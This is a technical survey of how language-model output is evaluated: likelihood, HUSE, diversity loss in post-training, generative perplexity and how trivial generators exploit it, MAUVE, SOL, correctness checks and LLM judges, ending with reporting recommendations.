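| Best language models at the time | 1.19 to 1.40 |
| SeqGAN after maximum-likelihood pretraining | 1.85 |
| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 |
| Recurrent GAN, no pretraining (estimated) | 3.31 |
| Uniform guess | 4.75 |

SeqGAN does produce probabilities, so its exact score could be used to check the sampled estimates, which were only about 0.1 bits too high. Adversarial training worsened SeqGAN's score by 0.14 bits per character, which makes 100 characters of real text about 16,000 times less probable. Its samples also looked slightly worse, so likelihood and reading the samples again led to the same conclusion. Tevet and colleagues note that the method supplies correct prefixes, so it can't show any advantage GANs have in continuing from their own output.

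### One error rate for quality and variety

Hashimoto and colleagues designed HUSE to measure quality and variety in a single score. The best possible classifier sorts a set of sentences, half written by people and half by the model, and HUSE is twice its error rate. The score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. It falls when the model writes gibberish, which is easy to identify as the model's, and when people write sentences the model could never have written, which are easy to identify as human.

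By Bayes' rule, the best classifier needs only a sentence's probability among human sentences and its probability under the model. It labels the sentence human when the first probability is larger. Twice its error rate then equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

The model's probability for a sentence comes from the model itself. In place of the human probability, Hashimoto and colleagues used the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the sentence is. On sentences from Reddit, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. The practical classifier plots 100 human and 100 generated sentences by model probability and average rating, then labels each one by its 16 nearest neighbours. Repeating this with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further drop in the score when the classifier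 also sees the model's probability must come from missing variety, so HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news stories | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines for news stories | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

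At a temperature of 0.7, ratings alone barely distinguish the generated headlines from human ones, but the combined score is half what it was. When the Buffalo Bills fired their president, a human editor wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the cooler model gave that phrasing an extremely low probability.

A newspaper that needs one headline per story would still choose the cooler model. HUSE treats an omission as being as serious as an error of the same size. If both probabilities were known exactly, it would give Model 1, which almost never answers B, a score of 0.501, and Model 2, which is wrong half the time, 0.5. HUSE penalizes omissions less than NLL does, since leaving out 5% of what people write can lower the score by at most 0.05, but it still fixes the value of variety in advance. Hashimoto and colleagues note in a footnote that some tasks require only that the model can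 produce some good output, while HUSE requires all of them.

### Variety lost in post-training

Post-trained models lose variety because they stop giving wrong answers and because they settle on fewer of the right ones. Likelihood rises with the first change and falls with the second, but a measure of variety alone cannot distinguish them.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated them in the 7-billion-parameter models of the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, the reasoning version kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity and the ordinary assistant version kept 34%. Models that had only reinforcement learning kept 93%, but were far less accurate than the reasoning version.

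They then repeated the measurement on correct answers only. The share of the lost diversity that remained as narrowing among correct answers was

- 83% on a test of following formatting instructions;
- 57% to 64% on mathematics;
- 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, two sets of programming problems.

By this measure, the model had mostly lost incorrect programs on HumanEval. A comparison of the programs' structure showed a greater loss of variety among the correct ones.

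*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of stories that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote beginning with "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including its setting, genre and main character's name, and the entropy of the labels served as the measure of variety. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models usually wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once helped but did not close the gap.

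When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their own models, those that gave held-out post-training examples a higher likelihood wrote less varied stories, because the examples were themselves narrow. Likelihood penalises a model for leaving something out only if the test text contains it, so a developer who measures NLL on curated assistant answers won't detect this kind of lost variety.

### Where the penalty is deserved

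A heavy penalty for missing variety is unfair on a task with one right answer and one attempt. The Olmo 3 reasoning model solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, against 56% for the pretrained model. The reasoning model's 16 answers to each problem were nearly identical, but that doesn't matter to a user who reads only one. The penalty is also unfair for a translation that only has to be correct.

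The reasoning models' lead can shrink or reverse with more attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on those problems by 24 points and the reasoning model's by 0.4, though the pretrained model still scored lower. On HumanEval, the assistant version solved fewer problems than the reasoning version on the first attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more within 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). A developer who plans to sample many solutions and check them should care about the probability a model gives to each correct solution, which NLL on correct solutions measures.

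In comparisons judged by another model, stories from the post-trained Olmo versions beat the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the number of effectively different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who asks for one story benefits, but a magazine that receives a thousand submissions from the same model does not. The reasoning version lost even more diversity, 78%, on prompts about contested values, where a single perspective may crowd out legitimate disagreement.

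If the output will be used to train another model, the penalty is fair, and the reverse language-model score measures the damage directly. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature of their maximum-likelihood model below 0.5, its samples were fluent, but a new model trained on them predicted real news no better than a table of word frequencies would. The penalty is also fair when the output simulates people, since a simulated population in which everyone gives the most common answer misrepresents most real populations.

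The penalty is also fair when users read a model's probabilities, or the agreement among its samples, as a measure of confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every Olmo model was less accurate when taking a majority vote over samples than when giving a single answer, because the samples agreed on the misconception. A model that outputs A 99.9% of the time when A and B are equally likely is badly overconfident, and its perplexity of 31.6 is a reasonable penalty. If the user only wanted one acceptable answer, that perplexity greatly overstates the harm.

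## Measures taken on the generated text itself

Test-set NLL is computed on human text, so a model can score well even if its own output is mostly noise. Researchers can address this by scoring the output directly. They run samples through a second language model, compare a collection of samples with a collection of human texts, or check whether each output accomplishes its intended task.

### Generative perplexity

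Generative perplexity is the perplexity of a model's samples under another model, usually GPT-2 Large. Experimenters compute it on perhaps a thousand samples.

Scoring the generated text itself has become standard for diffusion language models. These models fill in many positions at each step and in no fixed order, so they can produce the same text in too many ways for anyone to add up its probability. Developers can often compute an upper bound on test perplexity, but Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) warn in *Generative Frontiers* that the gap between the bound and the true value differs from one design to another. Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, report a bound of 7.65 on web text for their best diffusion model, against a perplexity of 20.49 for an autoregressive model with nearly the same network. Their bound comes from a training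 objective in which the network restores a text from one noised snapshot, while their samples come from 32 to 1,024 successive steps, so the bound may not describe the generator that people would use. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead between families, much as Lee and colleagues found for translation models.

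Generative perplexity can change far more than the bound does. In *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025) lowered a masked diffusion model's bound by 5%, from 23.05 to 21.90, and its generative perplexity by 55%.

A short derivation shows what the score rewards. Let G be the distribution of the model's output under its decoding rule, and R the scorer's distribution. For any text x, −log R(x) = log(G(x)/R(x)) − log G(x). Averaged over the model's samples, this gives

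average loss under the scorer = KL(G‖R) + entropy of G.

The log of the generative perplexity is the sum of a KL term and an entropy term, divided by the length of the text. The KL term is a reverse KL, with the scorer standing in for real text. The entropy is that of the model under test, whereas in test NLL it is that of the real text and so is the same for every model. A model can therefore improve its generative perplexity by writing less varied text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) proves that the best possible score goes to a generator that always writes the scorer's single most probable text.

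Suppose the scorer is a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. A generator that copies the coin perfectly has a generative perplexity of 1.96. One that always writes heads gets a better score, 1.67, although its test NLL is infinite.

The next table applies both scores to two models constructed earlier, one that writes noise 99% of the time and one that returns stored human sentences. The good model p serves as both the true distribution and the scorer.

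| Generator | Test perplexity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Good model p | 10 | 10 |
| Noise 99% of the time | 10.05 | at least 46,000 |
| Stored sentences | infinite | 10 |

Generative perplexity exposes the noise at once but cannot distinguish the stored sentences from p.

Small losses of variety can also lower generative perplexity. Pynadath and colleagues point out that if the KL stays fixed and the entropy falls by δ nats per token, generative perplexity falls by a factor of exp(δ), so a drop of 0.3 nats lowers it by 26%. When they compared three diffusion models, varying the temperature between 0.875 and 1.0 was enough to reverse the ranking. They recommend sweeping the temperature for each model and plotting generative perplexity against an estimate of entropy.

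### Four generators with no training

Repetition lowers generative perplexity, so developers usually report per-sample entropy next to it. This measures how evenly each sample's tokens are spread over the vocabulary, averaged over all samples. A text that repeats a single token has an entropy of zero, while 1,024 tokens of ordinary web text have about 5.5 nats.

Franca and Tong tested this safeguard with four generators that have no learned parameters, only counts of frequent tokens and phrases:

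- Top-k draws every token independently from the k most frequent ones.
- Mirror draws half a text in the same way and then copies it to fill the other half.
- Periodic lists the k most frequent tokens in order and repeats the list until the text is full, so every sample is identical.
- Phrase bank strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the most frequent ones.

Here are their scores on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with some trained models for comparison. MAUVE, explained below, is 1 for a perfect match with human text.

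| Source | Generative perplexity | Per-sample entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive transformer | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
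| Top-k, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic's text begins ", the. to of and a in", yet it beats eleven of the twelve trained models in the comparison. On LM1B, a set of short news passages, its generative perplexity is 29.4, lower than that of human text (56.9) and the best trained model (72.1). The other three are less impressive. Top-k beats only two trained models on OpenWebText, and its low entropy would expose it, as would Phrase bank's. Mirror passes on both generative perplexity and entropy.

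Periodic probably does well because GPT-2 is good at continuing a pattern that appears earlier in its context. The list starts again after the first 400 tokens, so more than half of the text is a repeat. This repetition doesn't lower the per-sample entropy, which is computed separately for each sample and ignores token order. A text that uses 400 tokens about equally often has an entropy near ln 400, or 5.99. The entropy in the derivation measures the variety of whole texts, and it is zero because every text is the same.

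Entropy across samples is harder to measure. Franca and Tong suggest computing the entropy of the tokens that the samples have at each position, such as the tenth. This position-wise entropy is zero for Periodic, but it doesn't detect Mirror, because each of Mirror's positions varies as much as if the tokens were independent. A batch of this size is too small to measure the entropy of whole texts directly. Nearly all of 1,024 samples will differ, so the simple estimate will be about ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write thousands of texts or billions.

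Adding a second score computed one text at a time does not help either. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that a generator with at most two different outputs can reach any optimal trade-off between two such scores. If every possible text is plotted as a point, with one score on each axis, a generator's average scores are a weighted mean of the points it produces. The best achievable averages therefore lie on the corners and straight edges of the points' convex outline, where each corner is one text and each edge joins two. The proof also holds if the score comes from a careful human reader.

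Generative perplexity is still a fair measure of fluency for models not designed to exploit it. Its ranking of the twelve trained models had a correlation of 0.90 with the preferences of Nemotron, a large language model that Franca and Tong used as a judge. But CoBit-M, the trained model with the best generative perplexity, came last on average over six measures that compare collections of text, partly because its samples resembled one another.

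### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind. It works as follows.

1. Collect several thousand human texts and as many generated ones.
2. Feed each text to GPT-2 Large and keep the list of numbers that the network holds at the last token. This is the text's embedding.
3. Group all the embeddings into clusters, human and generated together, usually with one cluster for every ten texts in a collection.
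4. Count the share of human texts in each cluster, which gives a histogram P, and the share of generated texts, which gives Q.
5. Mix the histograms as R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and compute exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. The first number falls if the model writes texts that people rarely write, and the second if it leaves out texts that people do write.
6. Repeat this for many values of λ between 0 and 1, plot each pair of numbers as a point, and take the area under the resulting curve.

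Mixing keeps both KL terms finite even when a trimmed decoding rule makes some texts impossible. For example, suppose half of the human texts are about sport and half about politics, each topic forms one cluster, and the model writes only about politics. With c = 1, three points on the curve are

| λ | exp(−KL(Q‖R)) | exp(−KL(P‖R)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

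A model that covered both topics equally would have 1 in every cell.

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, showed that MAUVE does not approximate the divergence between the two distributions of texts, as its developers intended. The KL between texts equals the KL between clusters plus the KL inside the clusters, and MAUVE ignores the second part. A model that stored one text per cluster and drew them in the right proportions would score perfectly, provided the clusters stayed the same. Removing every article from a text barely changed the scores, whereas shuffling its sentences changed them more. They conjectured that MAUVE agrees with human judges because of this insensitivity to grammatical errors, since good models rarely make such errors and differ more in coherence. Ordinary divergences computed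 on the same clusters worked about as well as MAUVE's curve.

MAUVE scores also depend on the number of samples. Every model that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and on OpenWebText the ranking of some models changed. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of samples.

Franca and Tong recommend a set of measures instead of any single one. For the quality of individual texts, they use pairwise comparisons by a strong language model, with per-sample and position-wise entropy as checks on variety. For agreement with human text, they combine four measures with different foundations:

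- MAUVE uses GPT-2's embeddings.
- Gradient Moment compares the average change that each collection would make to GPT-2's parameters in training.
- Energy Distance compares hand-chosen features, such as how texts mention people and places.
- Jeffreys coding divergence uses data compression. It fits one compressor to human text and another to the model's, and counts the extra bits that each needs for text of the other kind.

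Running the compression measure in both directions separates coverage from precision. A compressor fitted to text from the diffusion model ELF-M used 0.181 extra bits per byte on human text, while one fitted to human text used only 0.050 extra on ELF-M's text. ELF-M therefore generates plausible text but misses part of what people write. The compressors use at most two and a half characters of context, so the measure cannot detect incoherence.

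### Sliced Wasserstein distance

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the opening tokens of a text with random ones did not change MAUVE's score. Their newer measure, *SOL*, avoids both clusters and MAUVE's reliance on the last token. It keeps the network's vector for every token, so each text becomes a cloud of points, and compares the clouds from human texts with those from generated texts.

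The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to move one distribution onto another. It is expensive to compute in many dimensions, but with plain numbers it only requires sorting both lists and pairing them off. SOL therefore reduces each text to one number:

1. Pick a random direction and record how far each point of a text's cloud lies along it.
2. Sort these values, and take a weighted average of them with random weights.
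3. Do the same for every text, sort the human and the generated numbers separately, and average the squared gaps between the two lists.
4. Repeat with about a thousand directions and a thousand sets of weights, average, and take the square root.

In one test, Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 human texts of 1,024 tokens with copies of a single one. Per-sample entropy stayed at 5.437 throughout, generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, and SOL rose sharply. When every text is the same, generative perplexity equals GPT-2's perplexity on that text, so copying a text that was harder for GPT-2 to predict would have made the score worse. The test therefore shows that the older scores, entropy and perplexity, don't detect copying, though they don't necessarily reward it.

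SOL also agreed with human rankings of eight combinations of model and decoding rule slightly better than MAUVE did. With the same GPT-2 embeddings, the rank correlations for how human the text seemed were 0.881 for SOL and 0.857 for MAUVE, which is the smallest possible difference with eight systems. With embeddings from a newer network that reads text in both directions, the correlations were 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE.

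Neither measure detects factual errors. A collection of biographies in which every date was wrong by a few years would probably get almost the same scores as the correct versions.

### Checking whether the output does its job

For some tasks a program can check the result, for example by running generated code against tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Jo, Yoon and colleagues also tested their diffusion models on Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given ones, and raised accuracy from 45% to 56.3%. Such scores need no second model, and because the model is not given a correct prefix, they reflect any errors that build up as it writes.

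Tests of correctness need tasks with checkable answers, which excludes most writing, and they are only as reliable as the check. A test of a leap-year function on 2020, 2021 and 2024 would pass a program that wrongly makes 1900 a leap year. An answer can be right although the reasoning is wrong, and exact matching rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. Each problem also yields only a pass or a fail, so an experimenter needs nearly 5,000 problems per model to distinguish a model that solves 60% of problems from one that solves 62%, if the two sets are independent. Scoring one attempt per problem also doesn't measure the loss of variety that Nguyen and colleagues found.

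Human judges can rate any text, but their time is expensive, so they usually read little. In Franca and Tong's study, nine people made 300 comparisons of 35-word openings. They ranked text from two diffusion models above real web text, so such short excerpts may not reveal much beyond fluency.

Language models can judge full texts cheaply, but how well they do so varies widely. Nemotron rated 22% of comparisons as ties and agreed moderately with the human raters (a rank correlation of 0.67). MiniMax-M3 rated 93% as ties and ranked the random Top-k generator above most trained models. The judge that Amin and colleagues used had no access to the answers or tests, yet it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 91% of the time on school mathematics and 96% on programming. The solutions came from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of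 a stronger model.

Amin and colleagues also had their judge read eight outputs together, rate each one, and sort them by content. Their diversity score runs from 0 if all eight cover the same thing to 10 if all differ, and two groups of four score 3.3. They compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model distilled to need fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times better in all eight comparisons, but MDLM had higher quality in seven and tied in one, and it had higher diversity in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages, and a scoring model gives repeated text high probability. Groups of eight are too small to reveal a moderate lack of diversity. A model that chose at random from 1,000 stored stories would produce eight different ones about 97% of the time.

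In the same project, worse predictions also produced better samples. Lowering the temperature of three MDLM checkpoints to 0.9 increased their held-out loss in all 15 comparisons but cut generative perplexity by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. For the one checkpoint that the judge assessed, a sharper decoding rule also improved quality and diversity. Amin and colleagues trace this to parallel generation. Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion model can fill in several tokens at one step and draws them independently, so it may pair "New" with "Angeles" even if its prediction for each position is perfect.

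### What to report

A developer can cover most of these gaps with four entries.

1. **NLL on held-out text**, from the full distribution, to measure coverage. The text should resemble what the model will write, and the model must not have trained on it. A second figure, after fitting one temperature, separates overconfidence from missing coverage. For a diffusion model this entry is a bound, comparable only within its own family.
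2. **A measure on samples**, to test precision. If a program can check the answers, this is the share that pass, with the number of problems. Otherwise it is a judge's ratings together with a collection-level measure such as SOL or MAUVE. The report should name the embedding network and the number of samples, and include the score of a second batch of human text. On SOL's scale, for example, human web text scores 2.1 against other human text, and an autoregressive baseline scores 22.2.
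3. **Quality at several output lengths**, such as 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens. Kornhardt and colleagues found that GPT-2's samples moved further from human text as they got longer, which a single average would hide. The experimenter should set the lengths in advance, unlike in Pang and He's comparison of short and long questions.
4. **The decoding rule**, including temperature, trimming, repetition filters and the number of attempts. The developer should tune it for each model in a comparison, since entries 2 and 3 depend on it. Even numerical precision can matter. When Amin and colleagues drew MDLM's random numbers with 32 bits instead of 64, at the same temperature, generative perplexity fell from 107.1 to 42.5.

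If a model has good NLL but produces poor samples, the developer can lower the temperature and measure sample quality again. Better samples suggest that the model puts too much probability on unlikely tokens. If quality is good at 100 tokens but poor at 2,000, the developer can have the model continue human-written passages of the same length to see how much of the decline comes from conditioning on its own output.
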